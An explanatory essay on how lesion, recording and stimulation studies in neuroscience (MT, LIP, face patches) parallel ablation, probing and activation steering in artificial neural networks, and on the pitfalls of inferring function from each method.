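People who lose part of V1 say they see nothing in the corresponding part of the visual field. Yet they and monkeys with V1 lesions can still respond to some things there, an ability called blindsight. Whether V1 seems necessary for vision therefore depends on whether the experimenter asks people what they see or makes them guess. The signals probably take routes that bypass V1. Some reach the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond to movement in a particular direction. An abstract in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017* reports that after V1 lesions, fewer MT cells were selective for direction, but many still responded to the speed of moving dots and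 to how consistently they moved.

Damage around MT can make people unable to see motion. The best-known case is a woman called LM, who found it hard to pour tea because the liquid looked frozen. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* describes damage on both sides of her brain that included the likely location of human MT but extended well beyond it. Strokes rarely follow the borders of an area, so a case like hers can't isolate what MT does.

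Newsome and Paré made much smaller lesions in monkeys in 1988. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment. The monkeys watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random, and reported the shared direction with an eye movement. The threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for a monkey to be right 82% of the time. The day after the researchers injected a toxin into MT on one side of the brain, the threshold was three to eight times as high for dots on the opposite side of the visual field.

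Two control tests make this result convincing. The threshold did not change on the other side of the visual field, so the monkey was still paying attention. It could also still judge the angle of faint, stationary stripes in the affected region. This is a single dissociation, since no lesion in the experiment impaired the angle judgment while sparing the threshold. A pair of results in cats comes closer to a double dissociation. *Linking Neuronal Direction Selectivity to Perceptual Decisions About Visual Motion* (Pasternak and Tadin, 2020) reports that lesions in area 17 made cats worse at judging the direction of fine, slow stripes but mostly spared their judgments of coarse ones. After lesions in area 18, cats could still detect coarse stripes but could not tell which way they moved.

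With daily practice, the monkey's thresholds returned to normal within a week. The lesion had destroyed only two or three square millimetres of cortex, so the rest of MT could have taken over. But another monkey partly recovered after losing all of MT on one side, which suggests that other areas helped. *Recovery of function after lesions in the superior temporal sulcus* reports a similar recovery in monkeys' ability to follow a moving target with their eyes. This took days to weeks, and longer the more of MT they had lost. When a lesion also removed nearly all of MST, a neighbouring motion area, recovery was still incomplete seven months later.

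What MT is necessary for also depends on the task. In an experiment that Pasternak and Tadin describe, monkeys with lesions of MT and MST on one side of the brain compared the directions of two patches of moving dots, shown in sequence. When the first patch mixed many directions, the monkeys did badly only if that patch was on the affected side of the visual field. When the dots in each patch all moved together and the two directions were similar, they did badly only if the second patch was on that side. An experimenter who had used only the first task would have described MT's function differently from one who had used only the second.

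### When another part can do the same job

Suppose a downstream cell fires if it gets a signal from unit A or unit B, and both normally send one. Removing either unit alone has no effect, so an experimenter testing them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the cell instead needs both signals, removing either unit stops it from firing.

| Units intact | Output if either is enough (OR) | Output if both are needed (AND) |
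|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide the credit among units. To compute it for one unit, we remove all the units, restore them one at a time, and record how much the output rises when that unit returns. The unit's Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order. In the OR circuit, A raises the output by 1 if it returns first and by 0 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. By symmetry, B's is also 1/2, and the two add up to the whole output.

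The Shapley values correct the mistake of giving both units no credit, but they are also 1/2 in the AND circuit. To tell the circuits apart, we can compute the interaction between the units, where *v* is the output with the named units intact:

interaction = *v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither)

This gives −1 for OR, which indicates redundancy, and +1 for AND, which indicates that the units depend on each other. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* discusses applying this kind of analysis to patients. The analysis requires a lot of data, because 20 regions can be intact or damaged in more than a million combinations. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, which is much easier in a neural network than in patients.

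Some brain structures are partly redundant. Both the frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that destroying one of them impairs these movements only briefly, while destroying both impairs them permanently. The brief deficit shows that the two structures do not form a perfect OR circuit, since the surviving one needs time to adjust. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) adds that different people may rely on different systems for the same ability, so a lesion that impairs the ability in one person may have little effect on it in another.

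Later visual areas may partly compensate for the loss of one another in the same way. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex* reports that silencing cells in V1 more than doubled monkeys' thresholds on a visual task, whereas earlier experiments in MT and IT had changed thresholds by only about 5%. But the V1 experiment used a more powerful silencing method, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between areas.

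One of those earlier experiments suggests that the brain can compensate very quickly. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT cells that preferred the same direction. When the suppression was strong, monkeys judging moving dots chose that direction less often. The bias was small, equivalent to changing the movement of about 2% of the dots, and it faded over tens of minutes. It also mostly disappeared if the dots stayed on the screen for more than 350 milliseconds, even though the suppression lasted as long as the dots did. Fetsch and colleagues think that later areas changed how they used MT's signals. A researcher who used only long displays might have concluded that these cells were unimportant.

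### When the damage spreads

A lesion can also make a region look more important than it is. Suppose a downstream cell fires when its total input exceeds 6. One region sends it a constant 5, and another sends a signal that varies between 0 and 4 and controls the behaviour, so the cell fires whenever the varying signal exceeds 1. If an experimenter silences the constant input, the total never exceeds 4 and the behaviour stops, even though the silenced region carried no information about what to do. If the cell then lowers its threshold from 6 to 1, it responds to the varying signal exactly as before.

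Something like this seems to happen in songbirds. Otchy and colleagues (2015) found that briefly silencing one region in zebra finches disrupted their song at once, while birds that had permanently lost the region soon sang normally again. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that the silencing had disturbed activity in a downstream area, and that the song recovered once that area had adjusted its activity. Otchy's team also found that temporary and permanent damage had conflicting effects in rats, as The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* reports.

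Such a region is "permissive", meaning that the behaviour requires the region's activity but gets its content from elsewhere. An "instructive" region supplies the content. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* mentions the argument that recovery from a permanent lesion suggests a permissive role. But recovery alone can't show that the region was permissive, because another region may have learned to supply the missing content, as seems to have happened in the monkeys without MT. Newsome and colleagues recognised that their lesion results could also be explained if MT merely keeps some other area active, so they went on to record from MT cells and stimulate them.

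A lesion's effects can spread much further than one downstream area. Neurologists have long used the term diaschisis for the loss of activity in distant regions that no longer receive their usual input. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated how damage would spread through the known connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. When they applied the usual rules for inferring function from lesions, every rule, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong structures.

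The example with a constant input shows how a double dissociation can mislead. Suppose region P supplies the constant input that keeps the circuit for task A active, and region Q does the same for task B. Damaging P impairs only A, and damaging Q impairs only B. This perfect double dissociation correctly shows that the tasks depend on different regions, but neither P nor Q performs any of the computation for either task.

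Occasionally a second lesion reverses the effect of the first. In 1966 James Sprague removed visual cortex from one side of cats' brains, and the cats ignored objects on the opposite side of the visual field. They responded to those objects again after he removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side. One explanation is that the two sides inhibit each other. Suppose each side starts with a drive of 3 and loses half the other side's drive, which leaves 1.5. If the first lesion reduces one side's drive to 1, that side is left with 1 − 1.5, which is below zero, so the cat does not respond. Removing the other side ends the inhibition and leaves 1, which is enough for a response.

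Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models that reproduce paradoxical effects of this kind. They argue that researchers can still use lesions to identify which structures contribute to which functions if they also know the wiring, though they demonstrated this only for a simple network. Interpretability researchers are in a better position than neuroscientists to use this approach because they have the complete wiring.

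### What to put in place of an ablated part

The simplest way to ablate a unit is to set its activation to zero, but zero may be a very unusual value for that unit. In the example with a constant input of 5, setting the input to zero stops the behaviour. Replacing it with its average, also 5, has no effect, which correctly shows that the input carries no information about the task.

Replacing a component's activity with its average can also produce an unusual state. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the average is the centre, which doesn't represent any day. Researchers can instead insert the component's activity on another input. Each replacement removes something slightly different, and results can vary with the choice. Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda that found this sensitivity in a related technique.

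Ablations can also target one part of what a component does. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, makes 4, 6 or all 8 of a layer's heads spread their attention evenly over the available positions. The heads still pass information along but no longer select where it comes from. Ablating several heads at once also makes redundancy less likely to hide their importance.

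### Self-repair

Language models often compensate for an ablation within a single pass through the network, without further training. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, when it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, called "name mover" heads, raise the score of the right answer, "Mary". When researchers ablated these heads, the model did better than the loss of their contribution would predict.

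*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the compensation to two kinds of later head. Backup heads attend little to the name while the name movers are working, and attend to it more when the name movers are removed. Negative heads work against the name movers by lowering the score of a word that earlier parts of the model already favour. Removing the name movers makes the model favour the name less, so the negative heads suppress it less. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

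Only the backup heads take over the function of an ablated name mover. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the name mover removes both effects, so the score falls by 2. A researcher who measured only this drop would underestimate the name mover's contribution by a third, even though no other part of the model had replaced it.

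Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families and sizes, on ordinary training text as well as template sentences. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to small groups of units that normally erase some of a head's output and erase less when the head is removed.

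Another part comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the model's running total by roughly its overall size. Suppose two components contribute vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. The total has length 5, so the larger component contributes 4/5 = 0.8 after the division. If we remove the smaller one, the total has length 4 and the larger one contributes 1, a quarter more than before, although its own activity has not changed. Heeger's normalization model predicts the same effect in V1, where silencing one cell should raise the responses of others in its normalization pool.

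It is unclear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda point to some evidence that each layer slightly improves the current prediction, whatever it is. If so, later layers would partly correct an error caused by an ablation just as they correct other errors.

Self-repair is easier to study than recovery in an animal, because the weights stay the same and every component is visible. A researcher can measure a head's direct effect by ablating it while holding all later components at the activity they had before the ablation. Letting the later components respond gives the total effect, and the difference between the two is the self-repair.

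### Are selective units important?

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether the units that are easiest to describe are also the ones that matter to a network's performance. Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed units from image networks and measured the loss of accuracy across all classes. How selective a unit was for one class poorly predicted how much accuracy fell without it, so researchers could not assume that a "cat unit" was important just because it responded selectively to cats.

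Zhou and colleagues (2018) and Bau and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy separately for each class and found that removing certain units substantially reduced it for particular classes. This is compatible with finding little effect on overall accuracy. In a network that recognises 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognise one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so removing a unit that is essential for one class can have little effect on the average.

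The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows that researchers measuring a unit's importance need to specify what it is important for. Selectivity isn't enough to establish this, because the network may ignore a selective unit or have several others like it. Ablating the unit and measuring the effect on each class gives better evidence, though it can still miss redundant units.

### Removing directions instead of units

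Damaging single units can also hide a division of labour if the network's features don't line up with its units. In the earlier example, the directions of two features are rotated by 45 degrees, so both units respond to both features. If we set the first unit to zero, each feature's readout becomes an equal mixture of the two features. If we instead remove one feature's direction, we lose that feature and leave the other unchanged.

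*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) turned this idea into a test with three levels. A pair of tasks is modular at the unit level if each task depends on its own set of units. It is modular at the orthogonal level if a rotation of activity space separates the tasks into different subspaces (groups of directions). At the linear level, the transformation may also stretch and slant the axes, within a limit, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles. Each level includes the one before as a special case.

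Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step, on 11 simple tasks at once. They concentrated on two tasks with nothing obvious in common. In "Anti", the network must respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it must report the stronger of two stimuli. For each level, the test went as follows:

1. Record the network's 256 units during both tasks.
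2. Find a transformation of the allowed kind that sorts the activity into a subspace for each task and a remainder. Training favours transformations that let a simple readout perform each task from its own subspace.
3. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, transform the activity, set one subspace to zero, reverse the transformation and let the network continue.
4. Measure the accuracy on both tasks, then repeat with the other subspace.

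The score is strict:

dissociation score = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

Suppose removing the Anti subspace lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on Anti and 10 on DM1, while removing the DM1 subspace lowers it by 50 on DM1 and 5 on Anti. The score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and a good result from one lesion can't offset a bad result from the other. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the score is zero.

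The results depended on the units' activation function. Softplus turns negative sums into values near zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Tanh squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied much more during one task than during the other, so sorting the units was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks, only 30% did. Yang and colleagues had earlier concluded from such measurements that tanh networks lack this kind of modular structure. Searching for a better way to sort the tanh units raised the score only to 0.08, but rotating the activity revealed a clear double dissociation.

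The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks shows that the search is imperfect. Every rotation is also an allowed linear transformation, so the best linear score can't be lower than the best orthogonal one. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version that did best on a stand-in for the dissociation score, which was not always the one that did best in the ablation.

They also trained tanh networks on the task that Mante and colleagues had given monkeys, in which a cue determines whether to report the colour or the motion of dots. Even rotations failed to separate the two judgements. Only linear transformations succeeded, with a score of 0.28 for subspaces of 15 dimensions each. That score is better than it looks, because the highest we could expect is about 0.37, given that the intact networks were right about 87% of the time and would be right half the time by guessing.

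In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals, each explaining about three quarters of the variance. Removing these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Either the network didn't use them, or it had the same information in other directions. With such redundancy, removing a direction the network uses can have little effect, as can removing a single unit.

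Several checks suggest that the method doesn't find modules in everything, despite having so much freedom to choose a transformation. On the colour and motion task, random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 on average, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also scored low, as it should, when the two tasks were DM1 and the same task with a delay that required memory. The best linear score was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. These tasks share most of their computation, so any lesion that damages one should damage the other.

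These checks don't address every problem with lesions. Setting a subspace to zero removes its average activity along with its information, so some of the damage could come from losing a constant input that the rest of the network needs. This is a bigger concern for softplus units, whose activations are always positive. Repeating the test with average values instead of zeros would show how much this loss matters.

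Saha and colleagues report similar divisions in larger models, between the content and style of images and between the grammar and meaning of sentences. They tested these divisions by retrieval rather than ablation. For each test image, they found the images with the most similar activity in each subspace and counted how many shared its content or style. In one image model, neighbours in the style subspace shared the test image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. When the researchers could only sort individual units into groups, the ratio was 1.1.

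This shows that a linear transformation can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the model uses them separately. To show that it does, someone would have to remove the content subspace from a working model and see whether it could still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. Saha and colleagues suggest this experiment.

### Designs that separate rival explanations

A single lesion that impairs one task but spares a comparable one shows that the system relied on the damaged part in some way. To find out how, a researcher needs a set of lesions for which rival explanations predict different results.

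Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, did this with mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain are active during the delay, and their activity predicts the movement. Each side might maintain the plan independently, each might be able to restore it in the other, or the two might need each other. Another region might also hold a copy. Silencing one or both sides briefly, then letting them recover, separates these possibilities:

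| Explanation | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side works independently | The silenced side loses the plan | Both lose it |
| Either side can restore the other | The silenced side recovers it | Both lose it |
| The sides need each other | Both lose it | Both lose it |
| Another region can restore it | The silenced side recovers it | Both recover it |

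Hu and colleagues recount that the activity recovered quickly after one side was silenced, but had not recovered by the end of the delay when both sides were silenced. Only the second explanation predicts both results. Silencing one side alone would have left the last explanation open, and might have suggested that the premotor cortex was not needed for the plan at all.

The answer may not hold for every task. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports an experiment that disrupted the same premotor activity indirectly, by interfering with the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The activity came back even after interference on both sides. The paper suggests that other regions, perhaps involved in navigation, may have kept track of the information in that task.

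Experiments like Li's are much easier in artificial networks, where researchers can silence any combination of parts on the same input and undo the damage completely. They can also replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input and predict a specific wrong answer. If a head supplies the name "Mary" after "John gave a drink to", inserting its activity from a sentence about Anna should push the model towards "Anna". Ablating a head that merely keeps later parts active might lower the score of "Mary" by just as much, but replacing its activity in this way shouldn't push the model towards "Anna".

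## Decoding and stimulation as tests of what activity is used for

After Newsome and colleagues lesioned the motion area MT in monkeys, they still had to rule out the possibility that MT merely keeps another area active. They recorded from MT cells to see whether the cells carried enough information for the task, then stimulated them to see whether the monkeys' judgements changed. Interpretability researchers call the corresponding experiments on neural networks probing and steering.

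### Reading a variable from activity

Decoding means predicting something about the stimulus or the behaviour from recorded activity. A researcher trains a classifier on some trials to recover a variable, such as the direction of movement, and tests it on the rest. The classifier is usually a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold. A powerful enough classifier could recognise objects from the activity of the retina, but its success would be better evidence about the classifier than about the retina. Probing is the same procedure applied to an artificial network's internal activity.

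Newsome's team decoded direction from one MT cell at a time. Their rule compared the cell's spike count with that of an imaginary cell that preferred the opposite direction, and picked the preferred direction of whichever fired more. For one of the cells, the rule was right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. The monkey needed 6.1% to do as well on the same trials. The rule's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's for 76% of the 60 cells. So MT has enough information for the task, but this doesn't show that the monkey uses it.

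Two cells are enough to see the gap. Let *x*₁ be 1 when the dots move right and 0 when they move left, and let *x*₂ be 1 when the dots are red and 0 when they are green. A downstream cell computes

output = 1 × *x*₁ + 0 × *x*₂

and the animal looks right if the output exceeds 0.5. A decoder can read the colour from these two cells perfectly. But the downstream cell gives *x*₂ a weight of zero, so changing *x*₂ never changes where the animal looks.

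A third cell could copy the output and send its signal nowhere. A decoder could predict every choice from this cell, but destroying it would not change any of them.

Signals like these may be common in the brain. Yiling, Klon-Lipok and Singer (2023), in *Joint encoding of stimulus and decision in monkey primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 while monkeys judged whether a picture matched an earlier one. The activity contained information about the monkey's choice before the monkey responded. V1 may contribute to the choice, but later areas may also send this information back to V1. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) note that human brain regions that prefer one category often contain information about other things too. Hu and colleagues cite work in which Grootswagers and colleagues decoded object category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted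 how people categorised the objects.

Probes of language models have the same limitation. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that models can encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a model's activity and found that a probe's accuracy at decoding a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. Similarly, removing directions that predicted the motion and colour signals well had almost no effect in Saha's recurrent networks.

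A probe that detects a hidden trigger can still be useful as an alarm even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. But we can't infer from the probe's accuracy how the trigger causes the behaviour.

### Decision signals in the parietal cortex

The best-known warning about decoding comes from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which receives signals from MT and helps direct attention and eye movements. When a monkey judges the direction of moving dots and reports it by looking at one of two targets, many LIP cells gradually raise or lower their firing, and the change is steeper when the motion is stronger. We would expect this from cells that add up evidence until there is enough for a decision, and many neuroscientists thought this was what LIP did.

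In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues compared the two areas in the same task. They first measured each cell's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not the fibres passing through, and used electrodes a millimetre away to check that the cells had stopped firing.

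| Area | Average choice probability | Sessions with the area silenced | Fall in sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than activity in the other area did, but the monkeys apparently didn't need LIP. Silencing it also didn't bias their choices towards either target.

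The controls were good. When the researchers moved the dots out of the part of the visual field covered by the silenced MT cells, the monkeys did well again, so the drug had not simply made them drowsy. Silencing LIP did have an effect in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. In six more sessions of the motion task, the researchers put both targets on the affected side, which made it harder for the other hemisphere to help, and the monkeys still judged motion about as well as before.

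Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals were not critical for the decision and might reflect feedback from other areas or long training. They also acknowledged that other areas might do the same work in parallel.

Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found evidence for that last possibility. They mapped the part of LIP with the relevant cells in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz's team had. In the first 100 trials, which they analysed separately, every monkey chose the target on the affected side less often. In the sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were right only about 60% of the time when that target was the right answer, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was.

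The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by the 500th. It was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. The electrodes showed that the cells were still silent, so their recovery did not cause the bias to fade. Two monkeys tested at the end of a session still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so the compensation was specific to the task. An experimenter who averaged over whole sessions, after the monkeys had already completed several, could easily have missed the bias.

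This is strong evidence that LIP contributes to these decisions, but it doesn't fully explain Katz's result. Katz's team looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections let neighbouring cells take over faster, and that Katz's display gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. No one has directly tested either suggestion yet.

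Jeurissen's team found a consistent bias but no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. We would expect a bias if LIP in each hemisphere adds up evidence and the intact side still represents both options, but also if LIP just makes targets on one side more attractive.

Whether silencing LIP impairs a monkey's decisions may depend on what the monkey has to decide. Katz's team had put a target, not the moving pattern, in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells covered. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes a later experiment in which silencing LIP did impair decisions about visual patterns. It attributes the difference to Katz's 2016 experiment having tested only LIP's role in planning movements. For judgements of number, *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*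 reports that silencing LIP and a neighbouring area gave no evidence of a unique causal role, although other researchers had found number-selective cells there.

Researchers can also silence an area to find out where its decision signals come from. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measures choice signals in MT and V4 before and after stopping the local cells from firing. It measures them in slower voltage changes in the tissue, which electrodes can still detect when there are no spikes. If a choice signal remains, the silenced cells can't have produced it, so it probably comes from other areas.

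### Stimulating cells

Removing activity can show that an area matters, but an experimenter who knows a cell's tuning and adds activity can also predict which way the behaviour should change.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) stimulated cells in MT, where neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same direction of motion. They found a cluster with a consistent preference, placed moving dots in its receptive field, and had the monkey choose between the preferred direction and the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10 microamps through the electrode at 200 pulses per second for as long as the dots were visible. A current this weak directly activates only cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* notes that combining the current with a real stimulus may produce activity closer to normal than stimulation alone would.

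They tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of those, the monkey chose the cluster's preferred direction more often. In one example, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another, 20.1%. Both effects are large for such a small piece of cortex, and much larger than the 2% that Fetsch's team later found when they suppressed similar clusters.

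Two details make it hard to argue that MT only keeps another area active. At two sites 250 micrometres apart with opposite preferred directions, stimulation biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect also mostly or completely disappeared when the dots were outside the stimulated cells' receptive field. A general boost to a later area would not depend on the cells' preferred direction or receptive field. The current is also unlikely to have simply pushed the monkey towards a particular eye movement, because the target positions varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion.

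At about half the sites, however, stimulation had no significant effect. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* found that stimulating a neighbouring motion area biased monkeys' judgements but also made the monkeys worse at telling the two options apart. In earlier work that the paper reviews, this general disruption became more prominent than the specific bias at stronger currents, of about 80 microamps or more.

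### Changing how faces look

Arash Afraz notes in the Vision Sciences Society's *How to break the cortical face perception network* that most of the evidence that face cells help animals perceive faces was correlational, so stimulation was also important for studying these cells. In 2006 Afraz and colleagues had monkeys judge whether noisy pictures showed a face. Stimulating face-selective sites in IT made the monkeys more likely to choose "face".

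People can describe how stimulation changes what they see. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in a man who had electrodes in his brain because of epilepsy. He said that the examiner's features drooped and that the examiner seemed to have turned into somebody else. The researchers stimulated these sites seven times while he looked at real faces. He reported no such distortion on four sham trials, when no current flowed, or on three trials with nearby electrodes. When they stimulated the face-selective sites while he looked at a television or the writing on a balloon, he saw only slight changes.

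This striking result comes from very few trials in one person, and it does not generalise to every face-selective site. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports stimulation at 52 sites in the same part of the brain, of which 24 were face-selective. Only some of those 24 produced distortions when stimulated. The paper describes these reports as anecdotal, because the researchers had little time and limited equipment at the bedside.

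Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, used a more controlled task, in which monkeys judged whether two pictures showed the same thing. Stimulating the centre of a face patch strongly distorted their perception of faces. It had no effect on their perception of many other objects, but it did affect how they perceived some, such as apples and cartoon houses. Some of these objects did not activate the stimulated patch.

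That last result is a problem for inferring a cell's normal function from stimulation. If an object doesn't activate the patch, the monkey can hardly be using the patch's activity to recognise it normally. Yet stimulating the patch still changed what the monkey saw. Similarly, *It is not just the category* reports that stimulating a body-selective patch changed how monkeys categorised inanimate objects as well as bodies. The effect also depended on where the answer targets were.

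*Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* also found that stimulating one face region in a patient reduced face selectivity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. A distortion may therefore arise far from the electrode.

The case for face patches is stronger because silencing them also has an effect. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports that monkeys became worse at finding faces when researchers silenced one patch in a network of about twelve. Silencing tests whether the behaviour depends on normal activity, which stimulation alone can't do.

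### Steering language models

Steering is the artificial counterpart of stimulation. In a common version, researchers collect texts that show some behaviour, such as flattery, and similar texts that don't. The steering vector, **v**, is the difference between the model's average activity on the two sets. While the model runs, they add it to the activity **h** at some layer:

**h** ← **h** + *α***v**

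The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. Steering often works, but its effectiveness varies a lot between prompts, concepts and models, according to work reviewed in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). Strong steering can also make the model worse at unrelated tasks, much as a strong current impairs a monkey's judgement in general.

Researchers are still working out how to predict when steering will succeed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions, and when the activity for the two sets of examples forms clearly separate clusters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the two sets' averages had almost no relation to success. These results may be compatible, though they seem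 to conflict, because the distance between the averages does not by itself determine how much the clusters overlap. Clusters that are each 20 units wide can overlap heavily with their averages 10 units apart, while much narrower clusters can be fully separate with their averages only 2 units apart.

A change in behaviour also doesn't show that the vector works because of the concept it is named after. One control is to build a vector of the same length from the same examples with their labels shuffled. If this vector works equally well, the concept had little to do with the effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using other directions that disturb the model's unrelated outputs as much as the original vector does.

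Even a specific effect leaves the question that Moeller's apples raised. Return to the two cells for motion and colour, and change the weight on colour from 0 to 0.05:

output = *x*₁ + 0.05 × *x*₂

The animal still looks right if the output exceeds 0.5. Both cells normally vary between 0 and 1, so colour adds at most 0.05 and never changes the choice. But if an experimenter adds 20 to *x*₂, the output rises by 1 and the animal looks right every time. Stimulation can therefore change the choice along a direction of activity that doesn't affect it in normal operation.

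In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether real steering vectors work like this. They gave Qwen and Llama, two open language models, examples of a task such as translating English words into Spanish. They also made a version of each prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the task was no longer clear. The difference in the model's activity between the two versions is the natural change that steering is supposed to reproduce. They then tried several ways of restoring the right answer on the shuffled prompts, changing the activity only at the last word or word fragment. They scored each method by how much it favoured the right answer, with 100% defined as the effect of inserting the activity from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

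| What the researchers inserted or added at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The natural activity | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| The steering vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| The steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Four other directions, as long as the usual steering vector | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

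The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. The Llama vector was at least specific, since no other direction worked nearly as well. In Qwen, three of the four other directions worked better than the right one, and the fourth, a random direction, did clearly worse.

The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The model may also keep its record of the task at several positions or layers, in which case changing only one wouldn't be enough. Still, a successful push isn't evidence that the model normally uses the direction unless a push of ordinary size also has an effect.

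### From information to mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of both fields to propose principles for avoiding such mistakes. The central ones distinguish claims that researchers often confuse. A component may contain information that the system doesn't use. Researchers may know that a component affects behaviour without knowing what operation it performs (its causal role). They may also know the causal roles of several components without knowing how those components depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call the mechanism's organisation.

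LIP is a good test of these distinctions, because researchers have now studied it at every step:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What researchers know about LIP |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Decoding | Firing follows the evidence and predicts choices |
| The brain uses it | Removing or changing the activity | Silencing biases choices, at least until the brain compensates |
| The area has a particular role | Interventions for which rival roles predict different results | Undecided between adding up evidence and favouring one side |
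| The areas fit together in a particular way | Interventions on several parts | Nobody knows which areas compensate |

LIP's firing predicts the choice, but this doesn't show that LIP makes the decision, because information can be present in an area without being used. Hu's team suggest testing use by removing the information and looking for a change in behaviour. Katz's team did this carefully, but the result pointed to the wrong answer, or at least an incomplete one.

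Another of the principles covers this case. It correctly states that every inference depends on how researchers make the measurement, but it doesn't specify which measurement to change. Jeurissen's team looked at the first 100 trials because they already suspected compensation. The principles are more useful for finding a gap in an argument than for judging whether someone has filled it.

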